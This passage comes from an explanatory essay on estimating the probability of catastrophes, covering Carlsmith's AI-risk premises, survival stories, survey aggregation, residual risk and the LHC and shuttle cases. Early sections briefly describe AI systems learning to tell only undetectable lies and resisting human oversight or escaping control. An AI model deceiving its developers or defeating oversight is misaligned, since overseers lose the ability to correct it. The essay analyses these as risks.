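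The fifth premise raises a similar question, because smaller failures might alert people in time. Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots and thinks they would help, but he doubts they would be enough. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. For instance, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they cannot detect.

According to the 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, reviewers who used Carlsmith's framework reached estimates that differed by a factor of about a million. The chain of premises lets two people find the premise they disagree on most, even though it doesn't produce agreement.

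### Asking what must go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round. They think that a story about destruction invites listeners to call it speculative, while stories about survival, which may be just as speculative, escape notice. So they ask how humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years, and describe four ways:

- scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
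- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable any system that would try.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Destruction here includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy, so the results are not directly comparable with an estimate that stops at 2070.

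| View | Obstacles | Ban | Goals | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes mainly for good goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

(The middle columns give the chance that each safeguard works if the earlier ones have failed.)

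Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist is too confident, because every survival story faces a serious difficulty. A ban would have to hold worldwide although each country could gain by breaking it. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, and small risks accumulate. A safeguard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. To get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives obstacles and a ban a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must also give goals or oversight a 75% chance of saving it if those fail.

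This challenges people who dismiss the risk without saying why humanity would survive. But the estimate is still a product of four probabilities, so Yudkowsky's complaint applies to it as well. If a reader added four more safeguards and gave each a 50% chance, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to 0.4%. Cappelen and colleagues mention other possibilities, such as rival AI systems that hold each other in check, and accept that one could add a category for other survival stories, but they see no reason why this would justify the strong optimist's position.

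The steps in a scenario can also depend on one another. For example, if AI systems are in conflict with humanity because their goals are bad, they will also be harder to oversee. A reader who gives oversight a 50% chance of working because that sounds reasonable in general has probably not considered how well it would work against systems that are trying to defeat it.

The table also shows how quickly moderate disagreements multiply. The optimist gives each safeguard nine times the pessimist's chance of working, and the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times higher.)

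### When each step is uncertain

Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, although he could not have been sure of any of them. Alex Bates, a health economist who writes as Froolow, argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that leaving out this uncertainty matters. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, to estimate the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. If someone develops AI as capable as humans, these steps together would lead to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

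Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. When the same people estimated the catastrophe directly, their average was 23.2%. For the experts, multiplying the steps gave 29.6%, and the average direct estimate was 39.1%. Splitting the question into steps therefore lowered the answer in both groups, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by about a fifth to a quarter.

Bates then used a computer to pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The mean result was just under 10%, but more than half were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates calculated the typical result, 1.6%, by averaging the log odds and converting back to a probability.

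The results bunch at the low end because one low answer can make the whole product small, and a high answer to another step can't raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the product stays at 1.3% even if the sixth and last step is certain. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, with a small chance that it is very high.

The weakest part of the method is that it mixes different people's answers. Suppose the strong optimist and the pessimist from the table above are equally likely to be right. Their overall estimates average about 33%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each safeguard, the average falls to 6.25% and the median to 0.8%. The mixing creates imaginary people who are optimistic about some safeguards and pessimistic about others. That is reasonable if a person's views on different safeguards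 are unrelated, but people who expect AI to be easy to control are likely to be optimistic about several of them.

Bates acknowledges that the method fails if the steps are strongly correlated, but thinks the correlations in the survey were too weak to overturn the result. In reply to a reader, Bates multiplied each person's own answers together without mixing in other people's. The mean nearly doubled, to about 17%, and the typical value rose but stayed low, at 2.3%. The survey also measured the opinions of a small group who were already interested in AI risk, and a spread of opinions is not necessarily a good guide to how uncertain one ought to be.

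### Why an expected loss needs the mean

Someone who accepted all of Bates's results would still have to choose between 1.6% and roughly 10%. The mean is the right choice for calculating an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

To see why, suppose the biologists' 1 in 100,000 came from a lopsided view of the microbe. They are 99.9% sure that it is feeble, in which case the risk of famine is one in a billion. They give a 0.1% chance to its being hardy, in which case the risk is 1%. The mean is

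0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, while the median is one in a billion. Now imagine 100,000 microbes, each of which fits this description. About 100 of them are hardy, and on average one of those causes a famine. The mean predicts this correctly. The median predicts one famine in 10,000 batches of that size. With a billion lives at stake, the expected loss per microbe is 10,000 deaths if one uses the mean and a single death if one uses the median. Almost all of the expected deaths come from the hardy microbes, which the median ignores.

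Bates took the method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. For that question, the median is more useful than the average, because the average is a poor guide to what we should expect to see. Bates quotes an illustration by the writer Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky shouldn't surprise us, because it is as likely as not. A person deciding how much a risk matters, however, needs the average, because it counts the bad cases in proportion to their probability, however untypical they are.

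Averaging log odds can still be sensible for combining forecasts from several people. Bates defends it by arguing that 99% and 99.99% count as nearly the same opinion in an ordinary average, although the second is far more confident. But once someone has assigned a probability to each possible level of risk, the expected loss depends on the ordinary mean of those levels.

The mean can depend almost entirely on a number nobody knows well. If the chance that the microbe is hardy were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the mean would fall tenfold and the median would not change. That is a reason to report the whole range of possibilities along with the mean, and perhaps to find out whether the microbe is hardy.

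### Other routes to the same disaster

So far the biologists have estimated only one way in which the microbe could cause a famine. Suppose there is another route, in which it passes its engineered genes to native soil bacteria and these ruin the harvests. The biologists put this at 3 in 100,000. They cannot simply add it to the 1 in 100,000 for their original scenario, because in some cases both would happen, and those cases would count twice. The rule is

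P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the chance that both happen is 0.5 in 100,000, the total is 1 + 3 − 0.5, or 3.5 in 100,000. The biologists could also sort the outcomes into groups that cannot overlap: the microbe alone (0.5), the altered bacteria alone (2.5), and both together (0.5). They can then add these directly, which is easier when there are many routes.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* applies this kind of sorting to AI. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 38% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it occurred, would be due to AI. The essay multiplies these to get a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. It then divides by a 65% chance that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, which gives an estimated 26% chance of an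 AI catastrophe if that happens. It splits the 26% according to how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether their goals match people's. Within each group, it separates cases in which people lose control of AI from other cases, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI made more likely. A case that involves both counts only as loss of control.

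| | Loss of control | Other AI routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

(Rounding accounts for the small mismatch in the last row.)

These figures are rough. The essay gives no range for its inputs and says that nobody knows how the forecasters arrived at their numbers. The division by 65% also assumes that an AI catastrophe by 2100 would happen only if AGI arrived by 2070. But unlike a single chain, the sorting shows that, on these numbers, a perfect solution to loss of control would remove only about half of the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

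Starting from a total also helps to prevent exaggeration. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make an event look likely by splitting it into many alternative routes, the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a total of 64%, even though each 5% sounds modest. In Kaufman's simpler example, a person gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. These estimates contradict each other unless he thinks that any war would be against both. Someone who lists routes should therefore estimate the total separately and, if it disagrees with the total from the routes, work out which one to change.

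No list of routes is complete, so the total needs some allowance for those nobody has thought of, such as Carlsmith's extra point or two. An allowance based on past accidents would be better. Suppose that when new farming products caused accidents in the past, the safety reviews had listed the route responsible in 70% of cases. If this review is about as thorough, the listed routes make up about 70% of the total. The total is then 3.5 ÷ 0.7, or 5 in 100,000, of which the unlisted routes account for 1.5. Without such a record, the allowance is a judgement and can easily grow too large. In an early version of his cryonics estimate, Kaufman found that his "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure.

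Suppose the biologists prove that their original scenario is impossible. The gene-transfer route still has a probability of 3 in 100,000, including the cases in which both would have happened, and the unlisted routes still have a probability of 1.5 in 100,000. The total falls only from 5 in 100,000 to 4.5 in 100,000, so even a flawless proof may make little difference to how worried anyone should be about famine.

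An estimate for one route therefore needs to be labelled with that route. So does the risk that remains after allowing for the chance that the whole calculation is flawed. Carlsmith's 5% covers misaligned, power-seeking AI up to 2070, so quoting it as the risk from AI leaves out the engineered pandemics and the years after 2070. In the microbe example, a newspaper that gives 1 in 100,000 as the chance of a famine has understated the risk by a factor of five, even if the biologists made no mistakes.

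## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

The biologists' estimate of 1 in 100,000 holds only if their reasoning is sound. No argument can fully account for the chance that it is flawed, so anyone estimating the overall probability of the famine has to allow for that chance separately. Ord and colleagues show how to do this.

### The formula

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that never overlap:

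P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Applying the multiplication rule to each part gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The biologists estimate only P(X | A), the chance of the catastrophe if their argument holds. The reader has to estimate P(not A), the chance that the argument fails, and P(X | not A), the chance of the catastrophe if it does. An argument fails if it has a flaw serious enough to invalidate the stated estimate, so a misprint does not count.

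Ord and colleagues work through a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that its argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening even if there is one. The formula then gives

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second product, so if the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong. For the same reason, the report's figure hardly affects the total once it is low enough. If it had been one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

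The biologists' argument is less solid, since it concerns a new organism and nobody can measure the later steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of the famine if it does:

(0.00001 × 0.9) + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.001009

The result is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the stated estimate. We call this the residual risk, meaning the probability that remains after accounting for both the arguments against the scenario and the chance that those arguments are wrong. It covers only the biologists' original scenario, and the gene-transfer route would need a separate allowance.

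Both of the new numbers are rough, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Chance that the argument fails | If famine is then 10% likely | If famine is then 1% likely | If famine is then 0.01% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 53,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 99,000 |

In the bottom right-hand corner the allowance makes almost no difference, so the formula does not turn every low estimate into a high one.

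Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument could mean the danger is smaller than stated as well as larger. But when the stated estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value would be higher, so allowing for mistakes raises it. An extremely high estimate comes down for the same reason. For a middling risk the correction rarely matters, since it might change 10% to 10.001%. The stakes also have to be high, because an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

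### Errors of theory, model and calculation

A single guess at the chance of failure is hard to make and hard to criticise, so Ord and colleagues break it into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to the case in hand. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, it includes the positions and speeds of the bodies and a decision about whether to include the other planets. The calculations then turn the model into a number. A theory or model only has to be adequate for its purpose, so Newton's mechanics can serve for an asteroid although physicists know that it is not exactly true. The argument is sound if all three parts hold:

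P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

The last factor needs no condition, because someone can do a sum correctly whether or not the model behind it is any good.

Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as an example of a theory that failed. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the way heat travels through it. Nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside. The Earth is more than a hundred times older than he estimated, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

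In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. According to Ord and colleagues, they understood the theory, but their model left out the role of lithium-7, which turned out to contribute the bulk of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Physicists at the same laboratory had earlier been right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The laboratory's staff knew the stakes were high and worked in one of the most exact sciences, but they still missed something important.

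Calculations can fail for much more mundane reasons. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because Lockheed Martin software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Other errors stay hidden until conditions change. Programmers had used a standard Java search routine for nine years before someone found that it failed on very large lists.

Suppose we divide the 10% chance of failure in the microbe case in the same way, into a 2% chance that the theory of how soil bacteria live and spread is inadequate, a 7% chance that the theory is adequate but the model isn't, and a 1% chance that only the calculations are wrong. The chance of famine may differ in each case, because biologists could still rely on most of what they know if only the calculations were wrong, but on very little of it if the theory were inadequate.

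| What fails | Chance of this failure | Chance of famine if it happens | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 2% | 2% | 4 in 10,000 |
| Model only | 7% | 0.8% | 5.6 in 10,000 |
| Calculations only | 1% | 0.4% | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| Total | 10% | 1% on average | 10 in 10,000 |

On these figures, checking the arithmetic would be easiest but would remove at most 4% of the risk, so the biologists would do better to test their model's assumptions.

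### How often arguments fail

Nobody has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrow figures from other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research. The researchers who counted these retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions are for honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

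Hospital dosing errors are evidence of how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Across several studies, staff made errors in about 5% of the doses they gave, and 15% to 40% of those errors concerned the amount of the drug. They therefore got the amount wrong 1% or 2% of the time, in work where a mistake could kill someone. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

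Small chances of error add up over a long argument. Dar and colleagues' case for the safety of the RHIC collider takes about 30 steps to arrive at a bound of 2 in a billion per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

which is more than a million times larger than the bound. At 1 in 1,000 per step it would be 3%.

None of these figures directly measures how often arguments fail. The 11% is much too high, because a rounding error in a medical paper seldom changes its conclusion. The retraction rate is probably too low, because it counts only the flaws that somebody noticed and thought worth acting on. Together, the figures suggest that a careful argument which no outsider has checked has between a 1 in 1,000 chance and a few chances in 100 of failing. A reader who takes an estimate of one in a billion at face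 value assumes that the argument's chance of failing is also that small, and these figures don't support that assumption.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 the CERN laboratory near Geneva started up the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would make a tiny black hole that would settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

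Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the case for safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. CERN replied in 2003 that any such black hole would vanish at once through Hawking radiation, by which black holes should lose mass and evaporate. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned further work.

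Johnson's claim that CERN then stopped relying on Hawking radiation goes too far. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) still says that black holes should decay in this way, and adds an argument for the case in which they don't. Johnson also sees the series of replacements as a possible sign that the physicists had settled on their conclusion in advance, but they might equally have been repairing an argument as they learned more. Either way, experts believed the argument in the 1999 assurance, and it failed within two years.

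Giddings and Mangano (2008) did the further work properly. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* gives a series of arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it has failed.

There are two reasons to expect tiny black holes to evaporate. First, several derivations that avoid the weak points of Hawking's original one lead to the same result. Second, and more generally, in quantum mechanics a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law protects these black holes. They should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

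Suppose that is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most of them would start with an electric charge, because the particles that collide to form them are charged. Cosmic rays would have been making the same black holes for billions of years, and charged ones would have come to rest inside the Earth or, if they were too heavy for that, inside the Sun. The Earth and the Sun still exist, as do a great many other old stars like the Sun.

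The remaining danger is a stable black hole that has somehow lost its charge. Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, calls such black holes "slippery". One made by a cosmic ray would be about a thousandth of the width of an atomic nucleus and would shoot through the Earth with only a few glancing collisions. The Earth's survival therefore does not show that they are harmless, because the LHC might make a slower one that stayed inside the Earth.

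Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast a black hole would grow. The rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger short-range form to the ordinary one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to do any noticeable damage to the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even black holes that would pass through the Earth. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case, and either threshold could be wrong by a factor of ten without leaving a gap. Where the growth rate was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano made the assumptions least favourable to safety, using the fastest growth in the Earth and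 the slowest in the stars. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check.

They give no probability of disaster but conclude that there is no significant risk. Ord and colleagues praise the use of more than one argument, because a second argument makes it less likely that all of them fail. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

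The arguments in a layered case may share assumptions. The first two layers of this case do, but the overlap makes it stronger. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably also wrong about the loss of charge, in which case the black holes would stay charged and stop inside stars. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but does not evaporate.

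### How safe is safe enough?

Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. They count the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths, the world's population at the time. If society will accept at most L expected deaths from the experiment, then 6.5 billion × P(X) must be no more than L. P(X) is at least as large as the second product in the formula, so

P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ L / 6,500,000,000

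With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the right-hand side is about 0.00000015. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as this one contains a serious error. Then

P(X | not A) ≤ 0.00000015 / 0.0001 = 0.0015

The chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument has to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues stress that the figures are illustrations, but they think it would be too bold to claim so low a chance without a substantial argument. They conclude that the safety assessment should not have ended with the safety report.

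The inequality is correct, but whether the LHC fails the test depends on what counts as a flawed argument. If someone found a fatal mistake in the calculation about white dwarfs, a disaster would still need extra dimensions of the right kind, no Hawking radiation, and some way for black holes to lose their charge. Giddings and Mangano report that most physicists consider the first somewhat unlikely and the second exceedingly improbable, if not impossible, and they find the third very difficult to conceive. If, purely for illustration, these conditions have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, each assuming the ones before it, the chance of all three is one in a million, far below 0.15%. Even with a 10% chance that the white-dwarf argument is wrong, the expected loss would be 650 deaths, which is within the limit.

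Alternatively, a flawed argument could be one in which every layer fails at once. Physicists would then be badly wrong about several things and could say little about what black holes do, so nobody could defend a figure of 0.15%. But the chance of such a collapse must be much lower than the chance of an error in a single layer. The two unknown numbers, the chance that the argument fails and the chance of disaster if it does, have to refer to the same kind of failure. It is easy to combine a high chance of failure from small errors with a high chance of disaster that only a complete collapse would justify. Giddings and Mangano probably supply most of the substantial argument that Ord and colleagues asked for, although a product of three guesses has all the weaknesses of a long chain.

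A new collider needs its own safety argument. Peskin warns that physicists have little experience of cosmic-ray collisions above 100 trillion electronvolts, about seven times the energy for which CERN designed the LHC. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) therefore repeats the analysis for a proposed machine of that energy, and considers several previously unexamined ways for black holes to form in space.

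### The space shuttle

For most catastrophes nobody will ever find out how good the estimate was. The space shuttle flew often enough for people to check.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers gave the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

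The shuttles flew 135 missions before NASA retired them in 2011, and two ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

The early flights were more dangerous than even the engineers thought. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA study, used what the agency had learned in 30 years of flying to recalculate the risk of earlier missions. The spaceflight news site collectSPACE reported that a NASA analysis of this kind put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger disaster. On those figures, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a disaster, so much of the successful record that managers could look back on was luck.

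A manager who had used the formula would have estimated the risk more accurately. The same allowances as for the microbe (a 10% chance that the official figure was badly wrong, and a 1% chance of losing the shuttle if it was) give a risk of about 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times closer to the truth, but still about fifteen times too low.

This case is only limited evidence about hidden flaws in careful arguments, because the managers' figure hardly came from a careful argument. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames NASA's resistance to calculating probabilities, and quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". The case does show that an official figure can be wrong by a factor of a thousand when little supports it.

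Cross and Vesely provide better evidence about careful arguments in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. They report that new rockets have failed on their early flights significantly more often than detailed risk models predicted. The models usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and experience have removed many of its faults. Because the models have repeatedly underestimated the risk of early flights, analysts can use the record of earlier rockets to correct them. Detailed models do much better once there is experience to build them on. Late in the shuttle's life, NASA's model gave a risk of about 1 in 85 per mission, which was close to the shuttle's actual failure rate. The engineered microbe is like a rocket that has never flown, because there is no such experience to build a model on.

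### Objections to the method

Scott Alexander describes the same idea as the difference between confidence inside an argument, which is how sure you should be if the argument is sound, and confidence outside it, which is how sure you should be after allowing for the chance that it isn't. In his example, a forecasting model gives a candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less sure, because election models are wrong far more often than one time in a billion.

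The allowance for a faulty argument has to reflect how often arguments of the same kind have failed, because failure rates differ enormously. Someone with a calculator could identify the primes among the first thousand odd numbers with at most one mistake, but nobody could predict a thousand close elections that accurately. A juror who has studied the evidence for weeks can reasonably be surer than someone who has read a newspaper summary. The allowance is easy to misuse, because a person who dislikes a very small number can always object that people tend to be overconfident, without looking at the argument.

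One objection is that a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. In the blog post *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (2024), the physicist 4gravitons describes calculating that, even without Hawking radiation, a black hole from the LHC would not double in size before the stars burned out. He had assumed that it would swallow only what fell inside its horizon, the surface from which nothing can escape. A friend then found Giddings and Mangano's paper, which takes into account that the black hole's gravity also draws in matter from much further away, so that in some cases it would grow far faster. The calculation was wrong, but the Earth was no less safe, because the white dwarfs rule those cases out.

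The objection is correct, and the formula already accounts for it. When we gave the famine a 1% chance if the biologists are seriously wrong, we assumed that there would be no famine in 99 out of 100 such cases. The objection does refute anyone who treats the discovery of a flaw as proof of danger.

A harder problem is that P(X | not A) is close to guesswork, as Ord and colleagues admit. The sensible substitute is a rough estimate of how plausible the scenario was before anyone made the argument. For the microbe, this is the estimate an informed person would have given without the biologists' report but with everything else that is known, including how similar microbes have behaved. The estimate must also leave out anything that depends on the reasoning now in doubt.

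So the objection is a good reason not to quote the residual risk as a precise figure, but it does not justify leaving out the allowance. Leaving it out amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is usually a worse guess. If the biologists have a 10% chance of being seriously wrong, their estimate of 1 in 100,000 is roughly right only if the chance of famine in that case is about 1 in 10,000 or less. The company would have to give a reason for believing that.

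Ord and colleagues agree that people can know some very small probabilities, and cite Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery otherwise. They do not claim that nobody can ever justify a tiny probability, so lotteries are not a counterexample to their argument. The formula also gives the right answer for a lottery. Suppose your ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning if the draw is fair, and there is a 1% chance that the draw is crooked. You have no reason to think that a crook would favour your ticket, so your chance is about 1 in 10 million either way. Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong matters only when the event would be likelier if the argument failed.

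Another worry is that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so will not somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a catastrophe, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. The two expected losses cancel out. The microbe is different because the critics have described how it could cause a famine, and there is no comparable account of how leaving it in the laboratory could cause one.

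This reply works for the pencil but less well for a scenario with a very far-fetched mechanism. The chances on the two sides would then not be exactly equal, and a large enough loss could make a tiny difference between them seem decisive. Whether one may ignore such differences is a separate question about very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues add that their method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed. This claims too much, because although the formula is a theorem, it can still mislead if someone puts bad numbers into it.

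Finally, the argument applies to itself. Ord and colleagues might have made a mistake, as they readily accept. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a report's estimate at face value. The one-in-a-billion report then becomes

(0.9 × 0.000000001) + (0.1 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.0000001

or one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. The same doubt would bring the residual risk of the microbe down from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the stated estimate. The reply succeeds. Even someone who thinks the method is probably mistaken should raise very low estimates a good deal.

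### Checks that lower the risk of failure

People who want to rely on a low estimate can work to reduce the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Ord and colleagues think good checks could often cut that chance by several orders of magnitude, though they offer no measurements of this.

The simplest check is independent replication, in which a second group starts from the same model and repeats the calculations without seeing the first group's work. This should reveal wrong units, copying errors and faulty software. It cannot reveal an inadequate theory, because both groups use the same model. For example, anyone who correctly repeated Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age would also have got a figure that was too low.

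A second argument can reduce the risk that remains because the first might be wrong. Suppose another team estimates the risk of famine from the history of organisms that people have carried to new continents, and also arrives at 1 in 100,000 with a 10% chance of failure. If the two arguments fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. If the chance of famine is still 1% when both fail, the residual risk drops from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 9,000. But if both teams rely on the same theory of soil bacteria, there is still a 2% chance that the theory is inadequate, and a 2% chance of famine if it is. That alone adds a risk of 1 in 2,500, which further arguments using the same theory will not lower.

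A model that predicts rare disasters often also predicts smaller, more frequent ones, which people can count. If the biologists' model predicts that the microbe will escape from one test field in ten, and it escapes from six in ten, the model needs fixing before anyone relies on its estimate of the chance of a worldwide famine.

The last check is an opposing review team. Ord and colleagues recommend that one group of experts try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with several rounds of criticism and revision. This guards against people's tendency to find the result they hoped for, which affects protesters as well as companies.

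The reviewers need to be independent, which is difficult in a small field. Johnson notes that all five members of the LHC Safety Assessment Group came from CERN's theory division. Mangano was one of them, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position at CERN while he and Mangano worked on their paper. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the safety reports, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". None of this makes the physics wrong. A panel without ties to CERN would also have been hard to assemble, because half the world's particle physicists do their research there.

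More reviewers of the same kind may not help much. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnets burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the mistake.

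## Revising a low estimate when evidence arrives

Before learning anything more, a careful person should estimate the microbe's residual risk at 1 in 1,000. If a farmer then finds the microbe in a ditch, or a season of field trials ends without trouble, the estimate has to change. Bayes' rule determines by how much, and it is easiest to apply when probabilities are written as odds.

### Updating in odds form

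The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. To get the odds form of Bayes' rule, write the rule once for a hypothesis H and once for "not H", then divide one by the other. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, cancels out:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

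The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a farmer finds the microbe in a ditch two kilometres from the nearest treated field. The biologists think the chance of such a find in the first year is 60% if the microbe is going to cause a famine and 6% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds of a famine rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. If soil microbes turned up in ditches all the time, both probabilities would be 60% and the estimate would not change, however alarming the find seemed.

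Lowering the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to the biologists' 1 in 100,000 would take evidence about a hundred times more likely if the scenario is false than if it is true. After the find in the ditch, the evidence would have to be a thousand times more likely if the scenario is false.

Evidence that strong is hard to come by. Most of the residual risk came from the 10% chance that the biologists' argument has a serious flaw. If someone proved that it had none, the risk would fall to 1 in 100,000. Real reviewers miss things. Suppose they catch four out of five serious flaws and never object to a sound argument. If they find nothing wrong, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to 0.02 / (0.90 + 0.02), or about 2.2%, and the risk of famine is

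(0.00001 × 0.978) + (0.01 × 0.0217) ≈ 0.00023

or about 1 in 4,400. The review was worth doing, but it has not restored the biologists' figure.

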